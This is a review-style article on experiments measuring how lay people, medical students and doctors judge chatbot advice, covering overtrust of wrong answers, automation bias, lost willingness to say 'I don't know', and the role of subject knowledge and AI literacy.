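A much larger trial in China has finished, but its results don't appear to be published yet. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 adults and gave each of them one of 48 cases. Participants guessed up to three possible causes and chose one of four levels of care. They then used either the chatbot DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine and answered again. The researchers also gave the cases to 33 experienced doctors and to several models alone.

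The design improves on the Oxford trial by first recording what people would have done without looking anything up. However, the team excluded search-engine users who finished in under three minutes and DeepSeek users who finished in under six. The longer minimum is reasonable because reading a chatbot's replies takes time, but it also removes people who glance at the first answer and act on it. If those people tend to decide badly, the results will overstate how well DeepSeek users decide.

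No finished trial seems to have tested lay people with the chatbots of late 2026. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* describes a trial that is still recruiting. The trial, run by the Lahore University of Management Sciences, compares an ordinary chatbot with a more structured version intended to deal with incomplete descriptions and misread advice.

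### Old models, imagined symptoms and a weak control group

Both published trials used models that are now old. OpenAI told reporters that it had retired the model in the Oxford trial, and that its newer models make far fewer mistakes in urgent situations and ask follow-up questions about six times as often. These are the company's own figures, but tests by Pu and colleagues also found that ChatGPT now asks for more information in most of its answers. Lay people appear to welcome such questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants valued a chatbot that asked about their situation first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

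Follow-up questions from the chatbot should recover some of the facts that people leave out. More medical knowledge would probably help less, since Llama 3 already named a relevant condition 99 per cent of the time when it had the whole case. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4 per cent on American licensing questions, but the Oxford team found that such scores don't predict how well users do.

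A rough calculation suggests that better questions alone would leave chatbot users no more successful than the control group, which used a search engine. In the Oxford trial, participants named a relevant condition about half as often as their chatbots mentioned one. If a newer chatbot mentioned one in 95 per cent of conversations and its users still missed half of them, they would name one in about 47 per cent of cases, no more than the control group did. To do much better, users would also have to get more out of the replies. Newer chatbots may have made this easier, for example by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list of possible causes, but tests of the models without users cannot show whether they have. The Oxford percentages are therefore poor estimates for 2026, though people may well still find it difficult to choose among suggestions.

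Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford University, also objected that the participants were asking about invented problems, and that people may behave differently when they are ill. It isn't obvious whether they would do better or worse. Someone with a real headache can answer a question that the written case doesn't cover, such as whether the pain woke him up, and he has a much stronger reason to read the whole reply than a participant paid £2.25. But he may be frightened, or in too much pain to type more than a few words, and he has to notice for himself that the pain came on suddenly, which participants read in the written case.

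Studies of real decisions are scarce. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, found that experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice had mostly measured what they intended to do, not whether they sought care. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study of patients with real complaints. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added something in up to six conversations. The result is encouraging about the chatbot's ability to ask questions. But the study had no comparison group, and because a doctor was watching, it couldn't test what patients would do alone at home.

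Rebecca Payne, the family doctor who was the Oxford trial's lead medical practitioner, warned in a University of Oxford statement that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous, and the headache conversation supports her warning. But people in the control group, who used search engines and health websites, chose the right level of care about as rarely as those who used chatbots, and all four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors thought necessary. The trial gives someone with a worrying symptom no reason to prefer a chatbot to the National Health Service website, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot would make the decision worse.

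The Oxford trial also does not establish that either source of help is better than none, because participants did not record a decision before looking for help. Kopka and colleagues did ask for an initial decision. They found that after reading ChatGPT's advice, people were right about as often as before, but fewer were willing to stay at home when that would have been enough.

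## Experiments on whether people notice wrong answers

Participants in the Oxford trial chose among a chatbot's suggestions little better than chance. But they had also written the messages to the chatbot, so it was hard to tell poor descriptions from poor judgement of the replies. Other researchers have studied judgement alone by preparing the answers in advance, then asking lay people how much they believe each one or letting them choose whether to follow it.

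### Doubtful answers rated as highly as a doctor's

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer subscribers' medical questions. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four doctors then judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. The team labelled an answer "high accuracy" if no doctor said no and at most two said maybe, and "low accuracy" if most verdicts were maybe or no. By this standard, 44 per cent of GPT-3's answers had low accuracy.

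In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one answer apiece, without knowing who had written it.

| Lay people's ratings | Doctors' answers | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow it (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood it (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

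The low-accuracy answers scored a little below the high-accuracy ones but no worse than the doctors' answers. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, a summary of the published study, reports "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice". In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or a program had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and felt nearly as sure of their wrong guesses as of their right ones.

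The comparison favors GPT-3 because the doctors' answers were quick forum posts. One post about taping a football player's fingers is full of misspellings, and another repeats the patient's whole question before telling her to see a specialist. In a third case, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and needs a drain. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that there was no guarantee. GPT-3's answer sounds careful, and a reader who doesn't know where the air comes from has no reason to doubt it.

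The "low accuracy" label is also weaker than it sounds, because an answer could receive it with three verdicts of "maybe" and one of "yes". The doctors who gave these verdicts apparently knew that a program had written the answers. When six other doctors rated the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the forum doctors'. Some low-accuracy answers may therefore have been acceptable, and lay people were not necessarily wrong to accept them. The experiment is good evidence that lay people miss faults that doctors are unsure about, but weaker evidence that they miss dangerous ones.

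### Blunter mistakes about familiar problems

People were better at noticing blunter mistakes. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 15 short chatbot conversations about five common problems to 115 people, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. For each problem, two answers were right and one was wrong. The table shows how people responded to the wrong answers.

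| Wrong answer about | Called it accurate | Undecided | Disagreed that it was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% |
| Chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| Rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Child with high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% |
| Heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% |

The share of participants who called a right answer accurate ranged from 62 to 87 per cent, depending on the answer. Participants trusted wrong answers about two points less than right ones on a seven-point scale. Age, gender, earlier use of chatbots and confidence in understanding health information made no clear difference.

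The wrong headache answer attributed the headache to eye strain or dehydration and recommended rest and water. This is close to the dark-room advice, and more than a third of readers called the answer accurate. The wrong heartburn answer said that heartburn is never dangerous and told the user to ignore it. Many readers would distrust "never" without knowing any medicine, but nothing in the headache answer looks as suspicious. Readers can see what is wrong with it only if they already know that a headache with disturbed vision can be serious.

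Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people detect false reassurance more easily when they know the problem is dangerous, as with chest pain or a feverish child. Their figures support this for fever but not for chest pain, where fewer than half of readers rejected the wrong answer. Each problem had only one wrong answer, so the wording of that answer may matter more than the problem.

Some participants also rejected good advice. Thirty per cent disagreed that one of the right answers about the feverish child was accurate. A general suspicion of chatbots would lead people to reject both right and wrong answers, and would not help them tell the two apart.

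An AI program wrote the conversations, and Denecke and Gabarron judged which answers were right without asking a clinician. All participants read the conversations in the same order, so they may have grown more critical as they went. These weaknesses make the exact percentages unreliable but don't explain why people in this study noticed errors that Shekar's participants seem to have missed. A more likely reason is that people notice a mistake when it contradicts something they already know. Most adults know something about heartburn and fever, but few know anything about air trapped under the skin.

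### How well readers separate right from wrong

A person can trust chatbots too much in general and still be good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured both in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their first experiments, 122 American adults each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

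To measure how well readers told right answers from wrong ones, the team paired each right answer with each wrong one and counted how often a reader had given the right answer the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The readers averaged between 59 and 60 per cent, while the models' internal probabilities, which the readers never saw, scored between 75 and 78 per cent. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached readers through the text.

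Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This result is weaker evidence about everyday use, because the team deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 got only 55 per cent right and PaLM 2 only 50 per cent. A reader with the right level of trust for an ordinary set of questions would have looked overconfident on this one. The pairwise score avoids this problem, because it stays the same if a reader raises every estimate by ten points.

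After judging each multiple-choice answer, the participants gave their own. They chose the same answer as the model 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time, so they would have scored slightly better by always choosing the model's answer.

### What makes an answer convincing

Researchers have proposed that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth, length as a sign of effort, and confident wording as a sign of knowledge. Each of these tendencies would make fluent chatbot answers persuasive even when the answers are wrong, but the experimental evidence is stronger for some than for others.

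Shekar and colleagues' results seem to support the idea that people are more likely to believe answers they find easy to understand. Readers found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors', even though the two were about equally long and their scores on a standard readability formula did not reliably differ. Such formulas are based on things like word and sentence length, so they don't measure misspellings or a muddled order. However, nobody varied ease of understanding on its own. The effect could also run the other way, since people may feel they have understood an answer because they find it believable.

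An experiment with legal advice suggests that neither ease nor length explains people's confidence in an answer. Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, had ChatGPT and three British lawyers answer 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer. When they didn't know who had written the answers, they gave ChatGPT's an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new people, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Another group, who knew the source, rated both almost the same, with averages of 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers.

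ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words, compared with 170 for the lawyers', and scored as harder to read on a readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have taken complicated language as a sign of quality, rather than preferring answers that were easy to read. They also point out that lawyers tend to hedge. For example, one lawyer told a tenant whose landlord had approved her dog and then threatened to evict her that one argument would be hard to make, then explained when it might work. A client may need to hear this, but it makes the answer less comfortable to act on.

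The team did not check whether the answers were correct, so the study can't show that people prefer bad legal advice. But one pair of answers shows how easily a mistake could go unnoticed. A user wrote that his father had a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepted that name and explained the section as a ban on obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed the ticket came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, where section 5 concerns breaches of the traffic order for a particular road. These are different offences, and someone who read only ChatGPT's answer would have no reason to look for another Act.

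The evidence for length is better, because Steyvers and colleagues varied it deliberately. In a second set of experiments with 179 people, they had the models write long explanations, short ones or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words and its short ones 34. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their pairwise score was 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none, a difference that may be due to chance. Readers may take length as a sign of effort, or they may find five reasons more persuasive than one. The legal experiment suggests that other features of a text can outweigh length.

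Wording had the largest effect in the same experiments. Some answers began with a statement such as "I am not sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose clearly with each step. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers didn't become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one, but doubt can still be enough to make someone ring a nurse.

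Denecke and Gabarron found that tone had hardly any effect on how confident readers thought the chatbot sounded. On a seven-point scale, answers meant to sound confident averaged 4.9 and those meant to sound tentative averaged 5.0. The ratings followed accuracy much more closely, with the five wrong answers scoring between 3.9 and 4.3 and the ten right ones between 4.8 and 5.8. Readers apparently rated answers as more confident when they agreed with the advice.

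The two results are compatible. The tentative answers in Denecke and Gabarron's study relied on words such as "probably", which readers can easily miss, and nobody checked whether the two tones differed. An opening warning that the answer may be wrong is much harder to miss, but it helps only if it appears mainly on doubtful answers, whereas a standard disclaimer appears on every answer.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

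Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether access to AI affects people's decisions about whether they know enough to act. Participants were all asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon or the vehicle that a character drives, and could decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got such questions wrong.

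In the first experiment, half the participants could send each question to the model before answering. They declined to answer 6 per cent of the questions, compared with 36 per cent for participants without AI. Because the model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, the team repeated the experiment with stored answers. This time participants with AI declined 3 per cent of the questions, and those without it declined 44 per cent.

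The other three experiments added financial incentives. Some participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In the third experiment, the team announced this rule once, at the start. In the fourth, it repeated the rule with every question. In the fifth, it also repeated the rule, but the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

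| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without payment, people with AI answered 9.2 per cent of questions correctly, against 27.5 per cent for people without it. They also declined to answer far less often, so their share of wrong answers was higher, at about 89 per cent against 45 per cent. Only the third experiment measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI raised confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 without payment and from 37.7 to 73.5 with payment.

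Participants with AI were right less often than the rest, so people who already knew the right answer must sometimes have given it up for the AI's wrong one. Most seem to have copied the AI's answers. The team describes all 18 stored answers as incorrect, but two of them, a green turtle and a mostly white football kit, would have passed its own marking scheme. Someone who copied every answer could therefore have scored about 11 per cent, close to the score of unpaid participants with AI.

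Payment reduced the harm but did not remove it. Paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions in the third experiment, compared with 5.4 for unpaid participants, and 4.5 compared with 5.3 in the fourth. They were right more often and, in the fourth and fifth experiments, declined a little more often, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Averaged over the three experiments, people with AI would have lost about 38 cents over six questions under the payment rule, and people without it 5 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but they found no sign of this.

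The fall in "I don't know" probably overstates the change in people's judgement. The team counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer, along with honest admissions of ignorance. Some participants, whose basic pay was 30 pence, may have left a question blank because they couldn't be bothered to answer it. With AI, they had an answer to copy.

Marcoccia and colleagues think that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. Their experiments varied whether an answer was available, not how fluent it was, so they don't show how much fluency contributed. The confidence ratings also fit a simpler explanation. Under the payment rule, a person who feels 74 per cent sure should answer, so participants with AI may have kept their usual threshold and misjudged the answer. If so, telling people to hold back when they feel unsure won't help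 much, because they already feel sure.

### Puzzles that people could have checked

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Participants could work out the right answer themselves, which nobody can do for the colour of a cartoon turtle. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but most people first think of 10p, which would make the bat cost £1.10 by itself.

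Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Participants could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0 per cent when the AI was set to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give the wrong one. Access also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, and people who had faced more wrong answers were not clearly less confident.

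Participants consulted the AI on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 80 per cent figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm. It is an average over everyone with access, including those who never opened the chat.

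In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate with or without AI. In the third, some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been correct. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong AI answers they consulted, compared with 20 per cent in the control group, and did not reject right AI answers more often. Even so, their accuracy was 81 per cent when the AI was set to be right and 46 per cent when it was set to be wrong.

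These participants had all the information they needed to check the price of the ball, and checking it takes one addition, so a lack of specialist knowledge can't fully explain why they missed the error. Many of them apparently didn't check. People asking about a headache or an appeal are just as tempted not to check, and they are less likely to find an error if they do. They also rarely get the feedback that helped in the third experiment.

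### When deferring is reasonable

It may be unfair to blame participants for trusting a computer about a film, since nobody told them that the model was poor and computers are usually good at facts. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the question about the vehicle but were often right on the rest. A person used to such models would have had good reason to expect a correct answer.

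Marcoccia and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose questions on which the advice was usually wrong, so following it can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But whether a decision is sensible depends on what the person knew when making it. Choosing questions this way guarantees that following the advice does harm, and the results show that people fail to notice the errors, but not that their trust was unreasonable to begin with.

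The effect of payment is better evidence that the deference wasn't purely sensible. Paid participants consulted the AI less and got more answers right, which suggests that some of the unpaid reliance came from not making an effort. Ten cents doesn't make an AI's answer more likely to be true, so someone who had already judged the AI to be the best available source should have kept consulting it, and at most declined more often.

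Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their own figures show why. In their first experiment, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If a is the share of puzzles on which the AI is right, and people go on using it in the same way, access helps on average when

$$a \times 25.2 > (1-a) \times 14.3$$

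This holds whenever the AI is right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Participants therefore did slightly better with an AI that was wrong on half the puzzles than with no AI. However, an average over puzzles weights every mistake equally, and in medicine one missed brain bleed can outweigh the benefit of many good answers about colds.

Errors were also far more common in all these experiments than in everyday use of a good chatbot. A third of the answers in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment were wrong, as were about half of those in the multiple-choice and puzzle experiments and nearly all of those about films. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested an AI that is usually right. People might defer to such an AI even more, though they would also have better reason to.

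A lay reader's doubts would be a poor guide to which answers are wrong in that situation. Suppose a chatbot gets 5 answers in 100 wrong, and a reader doubts 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 40 per cent of the right ones. His pairwise score would be 60 per cent if ties count as half, about the same as the readers' scores in Steyvers and colleagues' first experiments. He would doubt 3 of the 5 wrong answers and 38 of the 95 right ones, so only 7 per cent of the answers he doubted would be wrong. Of the 59 he didn't doubt, 2 would be wrong, or about 3 per cent.

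If this reader rejected every answer he doubted, he would reject 38 correct answers along with 3 wrong ones. He would do better to choose which answers to check by how much harm a mistake could do, since even a 3 per cent risk of error is too high when the question is about a sudden headache.

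## Whether subject knowledge or AI literacy protects

People who doubt right answers nearly as often as wrong ones might judge AI answers better if they knew more about the subject or about chatbots. Most of the evidence on subject knowledge comes from doctors and medical students. They can usually answer a question before they see the AI's answer, so researchers can count how often the AI's advice changes their answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

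### Taking good advice and resisting bad advice

In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such experiments. Suppose a nurse answers 20 questions by herself, sees a chatbot's answer to each, and then decides whether to change her own. On ten questions she and the chatbot are both right or both wrong, so the measures ignore them. On six she is wrong and the chatbot is right, and she switches to its answer three times. On the other four she is right and the chatbot is wrong, and she keeps her answer three times. Her relative AI reliance is the share of useful advice she took, and her relative self-reliance is the share of harmful advice she resisted:

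$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{3}{6}=50\%\qquad\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{3}{4}=75\%$$

Someone who always copies the chatbot scores 100 per cent for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and someone who never listens to it scores the reverse. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would score about 50 per cent on each. The two figures need to be read together, because a person is telling good advice from bad only if they add up to more than 100.

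The measures leave out one large benefit of knowledge, which is starting with the right answer. A lay user who has no idea what is wrong with him doesn't have a correct answer to keep.

### Skin specialists with a wrong answer in front of them

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used these measures with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries, 43 of whom had finished specialist training. The doctors answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model program that searches guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer.

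The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with CORA's advice. Of the 736 pairs of answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. When the doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they took its advice 64.3 per cent of the time. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6 per cent of the time, so they gave up a correct answer in about a third of these cases.

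The two figures add up to 129, so these specialists did use judgement, but they would have scored higher by copying CORA's answers. The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5 per cent of the time. The doctors rejected 61 of its correct answers and 31 of its wrong ones. The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the doctors' improvement may also have come from thinking twice.

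The doctors' view of the sources made a large difference to what they did.

| Where doctor and CORA disagreed | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed supportive, doctors changed their answer 77 per cent of the time if CORA was right and 65 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Their own knowledge did little to help them tell when it was wrong.

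It was still reasonable to give weight to the sources, because in the disagreements where a source seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times and the doctor 23 times. But Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. If specialists overlook missing evidence in their own field, the student is unlikely to notice that a genuine page about migraine does not say that *his* headache can wait.

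The figures for wrong advice rest on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not vary the sources, and the doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Doctors already persuaded by the answer may have read the passages more generously, so the experiment doesn't prove that the citations changed doctors' minds.

### How much experience helps

Everyone in that study was a doctor, so it can't show how people with less training would have done. An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

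With correct suggestions, the inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers all rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, the shares fell to 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 per cent. Very experienced readers were therefore more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to rate a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and most hospitals would not tolerate a system that is wrong on 12 of 40 images, so the size of the effect may differ with real products.

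*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check independently. Nearly every medical answer is hard for a lay user to check.

### What partial training adds

Medical students know more about medicine than lay people but less than doctors. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 students in Marburg, Germany, on three written cases of rheumatic disease. Half of the students, chosen at random, could use books and websites, and in practice they nearly always searched Google. The other half gave a first answer with the same resources and then consulted GPT-4o.

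The students with GPT-4o named the right diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases, against 32.4 per cent for the control group and 71.6 per cent for GPT-4o alone. In the Oxford trial, lay people using the same model did far worse than the model alone. Medical training can't explain all of the difference between the trials, because the Marburg researchers gave students a prepared prompt and made sure that they entered the whole case, which removed the step where many Oxford participants lost information.

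Results differed sharply between the cases. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, nobody in the control group found the diagnosis, while 85.3 per cent of the students with GPT-4o did. For rheumatoid arthritis, the number of students with the right diagnosis fell from 25 of 34 to 18 after they consulted GPT-4o, and the number who chose juvenile idiopathic arthritis rose from one to 13. GPT-4o usually suggested this juvenile disease, which doctors diagnose only when the illness begins before the age of 16, although the patient was 20 and had been ill for four months.

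The published percentages imply that GPT-4o was right in 67 of its 68 answers about the other two diseases, and that the students were right in 61. The students' overall advantage over the model therefore came entirely from rheumatoid arthritis, which most of them had recognised without its help. Partial training protected them where they already knew the answer, but even then at least seven students abandoned the correct answer.

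After GPT-4o suggested the juvenile disease, two students asked it about the age limit and then kept their original diagnosis. Someone who didn't suspect that the disease had an age limit would not think to ask.

Before the students used GPT-4o, their more confident answers were more often right. After they used it, their average confidence was 7.0 out of 10, up from 5.2, but the researchers found no link between confidence and accuracy. Feeling unsure would therefore not have helped a student choose which diagnoses to check. The trial covered three cases at one university, so it gives only a rough idea of how often this happens.

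### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

Knowing about both medicine and AI might protect people better than knowing about only one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

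The researchers randomly chose half of the doctors to receive serious errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for those who saw the original recommendations. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, this gap of about 14 points in correct first diagnoses would be about 29 points on the three flawed cases.

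The course did not fully protect the doctors. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, but the trial can't show whether the course helped because every doctor in it had taken the course.

Other trials also leave the effect of AI training unclear. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors in Pakistan who had taken AI training scored 71.4 per cent with a language model and 42.6 per cent with conventional resources. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found almost no benefit from access to a model. Its doctors scored 76 per cent with a model and 74 per cent without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The training may explain the larger gain in Pakistan, but the doctors there also had much more room to improve.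 Only a trial that randomly assigned the training could show whether it made the difference.

### Who wants to use AI

In most of their studies for *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who understood AI less were keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. In each of the four groups the researchers asked, at least 63 per cent predicted that those who understand AI best would be the keenest.

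Studies have measured AI literacy with tests that had right and wrong answers. In one, 234 American undergraduates answered 25 multiple-choice questions about AI, then rated how far they would let a chatbot do four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower on average, or half a point for ten more correct answers. In a survey of 401 adults, people with lower scores also reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months.

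Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program can write a love poem is more likely to feel awe when it does, and awe makes people want to use it. Low scorers wanted to use AI even though they rated it as less capable than high scorers did and feared its effects more.

People with lower AI literacy are more willing to use AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as humour or emotion. In one experiment with tasks that don't seem to need these qualities, people with higher AI literacy were more willing to use it. Medical advice could belong to either group, since it involves both logic and sympathy. The studies measured willingness to use AI, not whether people believed its mistakes, so they don't show that people with low AI literacy rely too much on chatbot advice.

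These findings suggest that the people keenest to ask AI may often be those who know least about how its answers go wrong. Companies have little commercial reason to teach them this. Tully and colleagues conclude that businesses may benefit from aiming their products at people with lower AI literacy, and that explaining how AI works could make it less appealing.

### Who misjudges the results

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 Americans attempt 20 logic problems from the law school entrance test and send GPT-4o at least one message about each. On average, participants solved 13.0 problems but believed they had solved 16.5.

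A second experiment offered a bonus for accurate estimates and added a group without AI. People with AI solved 13.3 problems but thought they had solved 17.1, while people without it solved 9.7 but thought they had solved 13.6. Both groups overestimated by about four problems, so AI helped people solve more problems but didn't help them judge their scores more accurately.

Participants with AI also rated their own AI literacy on a questionnaire about technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores more (correlations of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second). In the second experiment, they were also slightly worse at telling which of their answers were right. People who claimed more skill in critical appraisal were no more accurate about their scores, although this skill ought to help most.

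The correlation between AI literacy and how far people overestimated their performance was 0.2, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation and doesn't show that one caused the other. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, therefore put it too strongly in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* when he said that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

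Self-report is the more serious problem. Someone who generally thinks well of themselves will say that they understand AI and also that they solved 17 problems. This could produce the correlation even if real understanding of AI had no effect. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that people with little knowledge may overrate it. Tully and colleagues note that existing measures tend to ask whether people *believe* they know a lot about technology. The same weakness affects Denecke and Gabarron's finding that confidence in understanding health information made no clear difference to trust.

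One set of results links low AI literacy to enthusiasm, and the other links high literacy to overconfidence. These can both be true, because wanting to use a tool is different from judging what one has done with it. A retired teacher who finds chatbots magical might consult one about every ache and still suspect she has misunderstood the reply, while a programmer might ask far fewer questions and be too sure of the answers. The people counted as literate may also differ between the studies, because one team tested knowledge and the other asked people to rate their own.

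### Knowing that chatbots err, and finding the error

Knowing that chatbots make mistakes mainly changes how much of their advice someone accepts. If the nurse with the 20 questions learns that chatbots often invent things and decides never to change her answer, her relative self-reliance rises from 75 to 100 per cent, but her relative AI reliance falls from 50 per cent to zero. On the ten questions where only she or the chatbot was right, her correct answers fall from six to four. Knowing more about the subjects of the questions could raise both measures.

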